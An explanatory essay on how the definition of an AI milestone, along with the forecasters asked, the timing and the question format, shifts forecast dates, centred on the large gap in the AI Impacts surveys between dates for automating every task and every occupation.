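# How the Choice of Milestone Definition Shifts AI Forecast Dates

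## What a forecast date for an AI milestone says

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often give a single year by which AI will reach "human level" or count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label with no agreed definition. That year depends heavily on how the forecaster describes the milestone, meaning the event or capability being forecast. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pooled answers gave an even chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation, the year was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart even though the two descriptions look almost equivalent, since an occupation is, on most readings, a bundle of tasks.

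### The curve behind the year

A forecast date is a point on a curve *F(t)*, the forecaster's probability that the milestone will have arrived by year *t*. The curve never falls, since a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. The median date is the year when *F* reaches 50%, and the 10% and 90% dates are the years when it reaches those levels. The curve levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive. If she gives "never" a 40% chance, her curve levels off at 60%, so she has a median date but no 90% date. If she gives it a 55% chance, she has no median date either.

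Probability curves for AI milestones tend to have a long right tail. On the question about every task, the pooled curve in the AI Impacts survey reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives two more points on that curve, 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. The probability therefore takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%.

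Individual forecasters have curves like this too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known proponents of early dates. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026), a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's future, presents Kokotajlo's curve for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year (the mode) is 2028, but Kokotajlo puts only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His 10% date is 2027, his median is 2030, and his 90% date is sometime after 2050. Ord divides the curve by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% after that. He thinks almost anyone who heard this curve summarized as "four years" would take it to mean between three and five.

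### One person's median and a group's

Nobody needed to write "2047" on a form for the survey to produce that date. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves year by year, and read off where the average crossed 50%. With *n* respondents the pooled curve is

F̄(t) = (1/n) · [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

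and the group's median date is the year in which F̄(t) = 0.5. So the "median" in a survey headline may come from a mean of probabilities. Other recipes are available. One can take the middle respondent's probability in each year instead of the average, and when Adamczewski did so the pooled curve started lower and finished higher. Early dates came out later, and late dates earlier.

Averaging the forecast years works badly because answers cannot be earlier than the present but can be any distance into the future. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which the survey team recorded as 100 million years. Among people who gave the number of years until an even chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. Three entries of 100 million years in a sample of 400 are enough to produce a mean of 750,000. For automating every task, the gap was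 smaller, but the mean of 1,310 years was still about 65 times the median of 20.

A group's date also doesn't show how much its members disagree. When the survey team asked for the chance that machines could do every task within twenty years, the median answer was 30%, but the 15th and 85th percentile answers were 4% and 75%. Respondents were more sharply split on occupations. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. A pooled probability of 50% can come from two such clusters even if hardly anyone thinks the probability is 50%. A narrow confidence band around the pooled curve shows how precisely a large sample estimates the average, not how closely respondents agree.

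### Conditional dates

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true. In the question about every task, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2047 date therefore excludes futures in which war or another catastrophe halts research. A respondent who took such futures seriously would presumably give a later date if the question included them.

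Other forecasters give a date conditional on the milestone arriving at all. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked a standing panel for the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this will happen if it does. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. The 2050 date covers only futures in which the panelists agree before 2100. If *p* is a person's probability that this condition holds, and *G(t)* is her probability of agreement by year *t* given that it holds, then her unconditional probability of agreement by year *t* is *p · G(t)* for years up to 2100. When *p* is below one, the unconditional curve is lower than the conditional one and reaches 50% later, if at all.

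### The parts of a definition

Everything so far concerns the curve. The milestone itself has parts as well, and a change to any of them can move the date:

- A definition that takes in wiring a house or performing surgery has to wait for capable robots, while one confined to desk work does not.
- "Every task" ties the date to the single hardest task, whereas "90% of tasks" lets the forecaster ignore the hardest tenth.
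- AI will presumably overtake the typical worker in a field before it overtakes the best tenth of them.
- A system that does a job at a hundred times the human wage passes a test of ability and fails one that sets a cost limit.
- Feasibility means that somebody could build the thing, and deployment, meaning that it is in wide use, can follow years later.
- A milestone may count as reached when the event happens, when a system passes a named test, or only when some group of people declares it reached.

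Three survey definitions show how differently researchers fill in these parts. One comes from Grace and colleagues, another from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the third from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers.

| Part | Grace and colleagues, every task | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
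| Physical work | Not excluded | Not excluded, if economically relevant | Excluded |
| Share of tasks | All | More than 90% | At least 90% in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Comparison humans | "Human workers" | Median human paid to do the task in 2019 | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
| Cost limit | Cheaper than humans | None stated | At most five times the cost of human labor |
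| Feasibility or deployment | Feasibility | Machines able to do the tasks exist | Commercially available |
| Who judges | Nobody named | Nobody named | A majority of the panel |

The institute's definition is the looser of the two newer ones on physical work, share of tasks and cost, but it is stricter in requiring a product on sale and a majority willing to call it AGI. A reader who sees both dates labeled only "AGI" cannot tell which of these differences affect the gap between them.

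Forecast dates for feasibility and deployment can be very far apart. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages: the capability exists somewhere, people use it widely, and society measurably changes. They note that when American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed first adoption by two to four decades. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. No standard delay separates a feasibility date from a deployment date. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

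Some definitions are not based on jobs. Sarma and colleagues list one that scores AI against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult in ten domains, one that requires AI to automate AI research, and several for transformative AI, which depend on how much AI affects the world. The parts listed above fit these definitions less well, though they usually include a share, a comparison group or a judge.

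### One belief, three dates

Changing only the threshold in a milestone's definition can move its forecast date by years. Suppose a forecaster's median dates for AI matching professionals on remote tasks (work that a person can do entirely at a computer) are 2027 for 50% of tasks, 2031 for 90% and 2040 for 99%. Without changing her view of the technology, she can truthfully say that AGI will arrive in 2027, 2031 or 2040, a range of thirteen years, depending on whether "AGI" means matching professionals on half, most or nearly all remote tasks.

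Her expected share rises by ten percentage points a year between 2027 and 2031, but by only one point a year between 2031 and 2040. If progress between the thresholds is even, raising the threshold from 50% to 55% would delay her date by about six months, while raising it from 90% to 95% would delay it by five years. The wording therefore matters most near the top of the scale, where definitions of AGI tend to be. Ord makes a related complaint that forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs come to depend on the last 1%, which may include jobs that people reserve for a human because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

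A second invented forecaster expects slower progress throughout. His probability of AGI reaches 50% in 2029, 90% in 2034 and 99% in 2046. If he publishes his 90% date and the first forecaster publishes her 99% date, the headlines will read "AGI by 2034" and "AGI by 2040", so he will seem to expect AGI sooner than she does, although he expects slower progress.

### Four reasons why two dates differ

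Two published dates can differ because of the definition, the people asked, the day they were asked, or the format of the question.

A forecast date depends partly on who makes the forecast. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked different groups when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (a person with a top record in past forecasting tournaments) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

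Forecast dates also depend on when forecasters are asked. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task went from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 a little over a year later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a group's date can move entirely because different people are doing the forecasting. The later survey round drew on six publication venues instead of two, which could have produced the shift by itself, but respondents from the original two held views very close to those of the full sample.

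Following one forecaster avoids that problem, but the milestone can still change between forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) traces Kokotajlo's median for AGI from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. The 2018 figure is a guess inferred from the 30% chance he gave to a differently worded event by 2040. The November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", and the 2023 forecast was for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Some of the movement in his dates may therefore come from changes in definition.

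Question format is the least visible of the four. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half their respondents to give years for fixed probabilities ("how many years until a 50% chance?") and the other half to give probabilities for fixed years ("how likely within 20 years?"). Both groups saw the same definition. For machines that can do every task, the median was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first format and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. The researchers do not know which format is more accurate, so their headline date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

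The kinds of evidence on definitions differ in which of the four factors they hold fixed. When a survey team randomly assigns wordings within one pool of researchers, the groups answer in the same month and differ only by chance. When a panel answers several questions in one sitting, the individuals are the same, but they can adjust one answer to fit another. On a forecasting platform, the written question stays the same for years while the participants and the news change. A model that computes dates for several milestones from one set of assumptions avoids differences between respondents, but its dates are only as good as those assumptions. Public statements hold none of the four fixed, because each speaker chooses the wording and the day.

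## Which milestones must come before which

Machines cannot do every task before they can do half of them, so a forecaster's date for the "half of tasks" milestone must be no later than her date for the "all tasks" milestone, however fast she expects AI to progress. Constraints like this can reveal inconsistent forecasts decades before anyone knows which were right.

### The ordering rule

Milestone B entails milestone A if nobody can reach B unless A has also been reached. This means that *T_A* ≤ *T_B* in every possible future, where *T_A* and *T_B* are the dates on which A and B arrive, and a date is infinite if its milestone never arrives.

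Take any year *t*. Every future in which B has arrived by *t* is also one in which A has arrived by *t*. The chance of A by that year is therefore at least the chance of B:

F_A(t) ≥ F_B(t) for every year t

The same order holds for dates. When a forecaster's curve for B reaches 50%, her curve for A is already at 50% or higher, so her median date for A is no later than her median date for B. The same is true of any other percentile, such as the 10% and 90% dates.

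The rule allows ties and doesn't specify the size of the gap. It also doesn't apply to the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 20% chance of arriving in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and a 40% chance in 2030. She gives B a 30% chance in 2028 and spreads the other 70% evenly over 2031 to 2040. By the end of every year, A is at least as likely as B to have arrived, and her medians are 2029 for A and 2033 for B. Yet her most likely year is 2030 for A and 2028 for B.

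One milestone can also seem to entail another when it doesn't. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 individual tasks and about every task at once. The pooled 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, about three years later than the date for every task. These dates are consistent because the every-task milestone only requires machines to outdo human workers, and machines could be better than mathematicians at attacking such a problem and still not solve it. Electricians do finish wiring new houses, so machines that outdo them must be able to finish the job too. The date for wiring a house therefore can't be later than the date for every task, and at 17 years it was earlier.

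### Groups of forecasters

If every respondent gives A at least as high a probability as B by a given date, the group's mean and median are also at least as high for A, because switching from B to A lowers no one's answer. Curve-fitting can introduce small exceptions, because the fitted curves for A and B may cross even though the underlying answers do not conflict.

If the same people answer both questions and their average probability is higher for B than for A, at least one of them gave incoherent answers. The size of the gap sets a minimum for how many did. If the average chance by 2040 is 40% for B and 30% for A, at least a tenth of the group was incoherent, because no one person's answers can differ by more than 100 percentage points. An average in the right order doesn't show that everyone was coherent, since coherent answers can offset incoherent ones.

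When two separate samples produce a violation, the cause may be chance variation between them, which a statistical test can assess, or the two groups may have understood the questions in ways that make them unrelated. No individual has contradicted herself. The 69-year gap between the dates for every task and every occupation is a violation of this sort, because different respondents answered the two questions.

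### Milestones with several criteria

Many definitions are lists. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes a question from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants. It asked when a single AI system would meet four criteria:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human;
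- answer questions well across diverse fields of expertise;
- do well on interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

A milestone like this is reached only when its last criterion is met. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four criteria a 50% chance of being met by 2030. Her chance for all four together cannot exceed 50%, because meeting all four requires meeting each one. It can be as low as zero. For instance, if laboratories had to choose between building systems that talk and systems that play games, the criteria might not all be met by 2030. If the four are independent, the chance is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

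For *k* criteria with probabilities *p₁* to *p_k*, the general limits are

max(0, p₁ + … + p_k − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all k) ≤ min(p₁, …, p_k)

The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one criterion is unmet cannot exceed the sum of the chances that each is unmet. If each criterion has a 90% chance of being met, the chance that all are met is between 60% and 90%, or about 66% if the criteria are independent. The limits are loose near 50%, where median dates come from, and much tighter near 100%.

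AI capabilities are probably far from independent, because better models and more computing power tend to improve many of them together. The chance of meeting all four criteria by 2030 would therefore be higher than the 6.25% implied by independence, but it would reach 50% only if all four arrived by 2030 in exactly the same futures. A forecaster who infers a 2030 median for all four together from a 2030 median for each has therefore chosen the earliest median possible.

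The tournament's single-system requirement can delay its milestone further, since four specialised systems might each meet one criterion years before any one system meets all four. *Forecasting AI Progress* avoids this delay by counting what machines can do collectively.

Adding a criterion to a milestone's definition can never make the milestone arrive earlier. Hadshar uses this to place the tournament's question between two questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, one with weaker criteria and one with stronger.

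### Order by meaning, by cause and by habit

The order of two milestones can come from an explicit requirement in a definition, as well as from what the milestones mean. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how AI might come to automate its own development, includes a milestone called the "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, can automate all of AI research, including choosing and interpreting experiments. Its definition requires it to qualify as an automated coder too, so it cannot arrive before one.

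Without that stipulation, the order would be less certain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes the superhuman AI researcher milestone more loosely, as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A company might accept somewhat worse code in exchange for much better research, so on that wording alone it could reach this milestone before the coder milestone.

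Other orders depend on a view about what causes what. The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers to come before artificial superintelligence because it expects automated research to produce the superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. But its working definition of superintelligence covers 95% of remote jobs in the United States, and AI research could fall in the other 5%. Human scientists could therefore build such a system while it was still mediocre at their own work. A forecaster who doubts the project's order disagrees with it about how AI will develop, but her forecasts can still be coherent.

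A causal order also constrains forecasts, only more loosely. If someone gives at most a 5% chance to B arriving before A, then her probability for B can exceed her probability for A by at most five percentage points in any year. In general, with ε as her chance of the reverse order,

F_B(t) ≤ F_A(t) + ε

and setting ε to zero gives back the rule for entailment.

Some orders come only from how people use the words. Whether AGI comes before superintelligence, for example, depends on what the speaker means by each. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" as a loose name for a group of its milestones. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses "superintelligence" both for AI that can fully automate AI research and for AI that can do all digital tasks, whereas the project reserves the word for something well beyond either. On thezvi's usage, superintelligence arrives at a point that many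 people would call AGI.

The same technical label can also refer to different milestones. Grace and colleagues use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a milestone that covers every task. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and requires only 90% of economically relevant tasks. Sarma and colleagues list a third version, in which machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Reaching the first milestone would mean reaching the other two, but reaching either of those would not guarantee the first.

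### Transformative AI and human-level ability

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, which makes it hard to place before or after milestones defined by ability. In an interview with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it as software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. More concretely, she described the world economy growing ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

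Cotra treats transformative AI as the easier milestone to reach. In her 2020 report on AI timelines, which Hadshar quotes, she calls HLMI the stronger condition because machines that complement human workers could be enough to transform the economy. For example, if AI did most of the work in science and engineering and left people the parts it was bad at, growth might accelerate long before machines could do everything. She told Filan that a "virtual human", able to do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person, would be "sufficient if not quite necessary" for transformative AI.

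The argument that HLMI would be sufficient depends on a premise about economics as well as on the definitions. HLMI excludes the aspects of a task for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, and those could slow growth, as could shortages of energy or land. Cotra estimated when developers could afford the computation to train a model that would transform the economy *if* people deployed many copies of it. The premise is more plausible for this milestone, which is close to one about ability and doesn't require the growth to have happened.

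HLMI and milestones based on observed growth do not entail each other. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants about transformative AI, defined as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. HLMI could exist for a long time without this happening if regulation or slow adoption kept it out of use. In that respect the growth milestone is stricter than HLMI, and participants treated it as a much higher bar than AGI. It is looser in another respect, because the growth could come from machines that complement human workers, or from a technology other than AI, since the definition does not mention AI.

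Under the same survey's definition, AGI is reached when either cheap AI can fully substitute for human labor or AI transforms the world to a comparable degree. AGI therefore arrives as soon as one condition is met, so its probability by any given date is at least as high as that of either condition. If AI-driven growth of 15% counts as a comparable transformation, it cannot come before AGI under this definition, though it could easily come before AI that can substitute for all human labor.

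Two different growth thresholds can have the same label. Cotra's threshold is an economy that doubles in two and a half years, which means growth of about 32% a year. Another threshold is growth of 15% a year, at which an economy takes about five years to double. An economy that meets Cotra's threshold also meets the 15% one, unless it is rebounding from a crash.

### Which pairs have an order

Only some pairs of milestones have a fixed order. In each row below, the milestone on the left comes no later than the one in the middle if the reason on the right holds.

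| No later | Than | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% of economically relevant tasks (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Every task, or HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Meaning |
| Every occupation | Every task | Meaning, if occupations consist of tasks |
| Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Meaning, by stipulation |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Expected cause |
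| Transformative AI, as an ability | Every task | Cotra's economic argument |
| World output growing more than 15% in a year | World output doubling in two and a half years | Arithmetic, barring a rebound |

The row on occupations matters most for the survey evidence. Grace and colleagues call their milestone about occupations "full automation of labor" (FAOL). They observe that reaching HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has been reached or to suggest that it is close, though they add that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, calls the two questions "logically similar". The implication is weaker in the other direction, because some tasks may belong to no occupation. If occupations do consist of tasks, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it decades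 later.

A forecaster can coherently date some pairs of milestones in either order. An automated coder could come before or after a machine that can replace truck drivers, since neither skill includes the other. Sarma and colleagues think AI may do most economically valuable work before it can set and pursue its own goals, but the reverse is conceivable. HLMI also does not entail AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because machines in a laboratory could be able to do every task before any such product was on sale or any panel had voted on it.

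### When the rule does not apply

The rule applies only when both probabilities rest on the same assumptions. In the AI Impacts survey, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without disruption. A respondent might think there is a 40% chance that a catastrophe halts research for good. Suppose she gives both milestones an 80% chance by 2060 if research continues and no chance if it halts. She would then answer 80% for every task (HLMI) and 0.6 × 80% = 48% for every occupation. These answers reverse the order the rule requires, even though her beliefs are consistent.

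A condition can explain only a limited gap between the two answers, though. If B entails A and the condition has probability *c*, the respondent's unconditional chance for A must be at least *c* times her conditional chance for B. If this respondent had said 20% for occupations, the chance of a catastrophe could not have explained so low an answer.

The conditions attached to forecasts also affect comparisons outside surveys. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Thezvi put the chance somewhat below 50%, but he allows for a coordinated slowdown, which may explain part of the gap.

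Mixing feasibility with deployment can also remove the order between milestones. If B entails A, then wide use of B still entails that A is feasible, but the feasibility of B does not entail that A is in wide use, since a company might have a system that can do everything and not release it. Sarma and colleagues read FAOL as requiring economic deployment, even though survey respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. On that reading, FAOL can come long after HLMI without contradiction.

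Dates conditional on arrival can mislead when a milestone may never arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives milestone A a 20% chance by 2040, 45% by 2070 and 90% by 2100. She thinks milestone B will come from an early breakthrough or probably not at all, so she gives it 15% by 2040 and only 20% by 2100. A is at least as likely as B throughout. Yet if each milestone arrives by 2100, her median date for A is 2070 and her median for B is before 2040. B, the harder milestone, appears to come first because its median leaves out the 80% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100.

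## Surveys that asked about all tasks and about all occupations

AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking each one either when AI could do every task or when it could do every occupation. In each survey, the forecast date for occupations was 69 to 104 years later than the date for tasks. If occupations consist of tasks, the occupation date should have been no later than the task date.

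### Who answered which question

For the 2016 survey, the team wrote to everyone who had published the previous year at NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 responded. In summer 2022 they invited a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 they sent invitations to about 18,500 working email addresses, offering $50 for a survey that took roughly 16 minutes, and 15% responded.

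To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each participant only some of the questions. A diagram of the 2023 questionnaire in the preprint by Grace and colleagues shows that the team assigned participants to blocks of questions at random. AI Impacts' own page on that round, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), confirms that some participants forecast a date for HLMI (every task) and others for FAOL (every occupation). The groups were unequal because the team gave more people the questions it considered more important. After the team removed invalid answers, 1,714 people had forecast a date for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

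The fixed-probability and fixed-year question formats were about equally common in both groups, so the format cannot explain why the groups' dates differ.

### The two definitions

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires that machines can do every task without human help, beating human workers on both quality and cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to every occupation. Both sets of questions included instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

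The main difference is therefore between "task" and "occupation". The FAOL definition blurs even that difference, because it requires that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", where "the task" means the whole occupation. If respondents read "task" the same way under HLMI, the tasks that machines must master would include whole occupations such as surgery, and HLMI could not arrive before FAOL.

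A smaller difference in wording also favors an earlier date for FAOL, which requires only that machines "could be built" to do the work, whereas HLMI requires machines that "can" do it.

The team meant the two questions to measure much the same thing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists three ways the 2016 questionnaire elicited predictions about HLMI: asking about it directly, asking about occupations, and extrapolating from recent progress.

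### The dates

Grace and colleagues give these pooled dates for the three rounds. The gaps in the last row are the differences between the 50% dates.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who dated HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| People who dated FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
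| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50%, in years | 75 | 104 | 69 |

The 2016 counts include answers that the team would have removed in later rounds. The 2016 survey's 50% date for FAOL also appears as 2138, because the original paper gives the wait as 122 years in its main text and 120 in its abstract.

The order is already wrong at the 10% dates, though the gap is much smaller. In the 2023 survey, the FAOL curve reached 10% ten years after the HLMI curve did, and 50% sixty-nine years after. The raw answers differ in the same direction, with medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL in the fixed-probabilities format, so the pooling method did not create the gap, although it affects the gap's size.

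The specific year 2116 is not very reliable. About half the respondents answered in the fixed-years format, which asked for the probability of FAOL 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so they gave no probabilities for years after 2073. The rest of each of their curves is extrapolated from those three answers.

The FAOL date has also been much less stable than the HLMI date. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the changes between 2022 and 2023 among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The average predicted wait fell by about 12 years for HLMI, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17, and by about 38 years for FAOL, with a wider interval from 13 to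 62.

In these surveys, the wording of the question affected the forecast date much more than the choice of experts did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares its HLMI result with a survey by Toby Walsh, who put an almost identical question to other experts. The median answer was 2065 among Walsh's roboticists, 2061 among his AI experts and 2057 among the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. The range across the three groups is eight years, compared with a gap of 75 years between the two wordings within the 2016 survey.

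Forecasts differed more by region than by specialty. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. In the same paper, the forecasts for FAOL are 104 years for the Asian group and 169 for the North American group. Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI therefore made the forecast 74 years later for the Asian group and 95 years later for the North American group. Both shifts are larger than the 44-year difference between the two groups' HLMI forecasts.

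The third method gave a date close to HLMI's. In 2023 the team asked participants how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. At a constant pace, the median projection was 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, because an area can be a method, such as reinforcement learning, and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do every task.

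Other forecasts from about the same time were also closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL dates. Grace and colleagues list several based on people's judgment, with medians from 2039 to 2060, all earlier than the FAOL dates. However, some of these forecasts were about AGI and others about transformative AI, so their agreement with the HLMI date may be partly due to chance.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in July 2025 that the results would be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). If the new 50% date for HLMI were 2042, it would be five years earlier than in 2023, but readers could not tell from that date alone whether the gap between HLMI and FAOL had narrowed. If the gap were still 69 years, the FAOL date would be 2111.

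### Occupations with later dates than HLMI

Participants in the FAOL block first estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. After that, they gave a date for FAOL.

If each of these occupations consists of tasks, none should have a later date than HLMI. Truck driver and retail salesperson met this requirement in 2023, but in a chart of that year's results, Grace and colleagues place surgeon after HLMI and AI researcher later still.

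In 2016 the surgeon date (2053) came before the HLMI date (2061), as it should. By 2023 the HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier and the surgeon date had moved later, which put surgeon at least six years after HLMI. The estimates for AI researcher were already out of order in 2016. They were 80 years for respondents from Europe, 109 for those from Asia and 124 for those from North America, compared with a pooled estimate of 45 years for HLMI.

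These two occupations matter because FAOL depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate. Respondents might give a late FAOL date because they are thinking of some obscure job that machines may never master, but that cannot explain a late date for AI researcher, an occupation the team named and the respondents know firsthand.

The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives 12 years for replicating a machine-learning paper. It gives 19 years for carrying out a study from a one-sentence description and writing it up well enough for a leading conference, without further human input. That puts the second task at 2042, five years before HLMI. The occupation of AI researcher comes after HLMI, more than a decade later than that task. The two dates are compatible, since researchers also choose questions, win funding and supervise students. But the gap is still surprising, because producing such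 papers is a large part of the job.

The forecasts for individual tasks do not clearly conflict with the forecast for HLMI. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, only the unsolved mathematics problem had a later date than HLMI, and that order is coherent. The latest of the other tasks was routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, at 22 years, two years before HLMI. The main conflict is therefore between the forecasts for occupations and for HLMI.

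The 2016 results contain another violation, which involves only occupations. Respondents from Asia predicted that the job of AI researcher would be automated in 109 years and that every occupation would be automated in 104. Machines cannot master every occupation before they master one of them, whatever an occupation consists of. This violation may result from curve-fitting or the small sample, since only 97 people in the whole survey gave forecasts for FAOL. It is also far smaller than the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

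When participants in 2023 named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines would master, 91 answers fell under computer and mathematical work, the largest category. Life, physical and social science had 77, healthcare 56, management 49, and arts, entertainment and media 39. Many of these AI researchers thus expected occupations close to their own to be among the last.

Forecasts for these last occupations shifted by roughly as much as forecasts for FAOL. Between 2022 and 2023, the average predicted wait fell by about 32 years for the occupation respondents named and by about 38 years for FAOL. Respondents seem to have understood that full automation can't happen before the last occupation is automated, which makes it harder to dismiss their FAOL answers as careless.

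### What the random split can establish

The survey assigned people to blocks at random, so the two groups should have held the same views on average. Low response rates could make both dates unrepresentative of AI researchers as a whole, but they do not undermine the comparison between the groups, because people decided whether to take part without knowing which block they would receive. Skipped questions could have made the groups less alike, though over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it.

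The wider choice of venues in 2023 does not explain the gap either. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with authors from the four new venues, and the 50% dates differed by about six years for FAOL and about three months for HLMI. Chance is not a plausible cause either, because the gap is large and recurred in three separate samples, so something in the questions must have produced most of it.

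However, the HLMI and FAOL questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI block asked respondents to assume undisrupted science, and only the FAOL block asked about particular occupations first. In the fixed-years format, the furthest year was 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, a mistake the team kept so that the rounds would remain comparable. The gap is the combined effect of all these differences, and how much each contributes cannot be determined from the surveys.

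Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They call the gap a framing effect only insofar as HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event.

No respondent dated both milestones, so the surveys cannot identify anyone who holds contradictory beliefs. But because respondents were split at random, we can estimate how many would contradict themselves if they answered both questions as they would have answered each alone. In the 2023 survey, the pooled chance of HLMI passed 20% in 2031, while the pooled chance of FAOL reached only 10% in 2037. The average probability for 2037 was therefore more than ten percentage points higher for HLMI than for FAOL. If occupations consist of tasks, and one group had given both sets of answers under the same assumptions about the future of science, more than a tenth of its members would have contradicted themselves. The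 actual share could be lower, since people who saw the questions side by side might notice the conflict and change an answer.

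## Why the answers for tasks and occupations lie so far apart

The gap remained in the survey's fourth round. AI Impacts questioned researchers in December 2024 and published their answers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives 50% dates of 2042 for every task (HLMI) and 2098 for every occupation (FAOL). This 56-year gap is the narrowest in the series, but the ratio between the two waits has grown with each new round. The wait for FAOL was 2.7 times the wait for HLMI in 2016, 3.7 times in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

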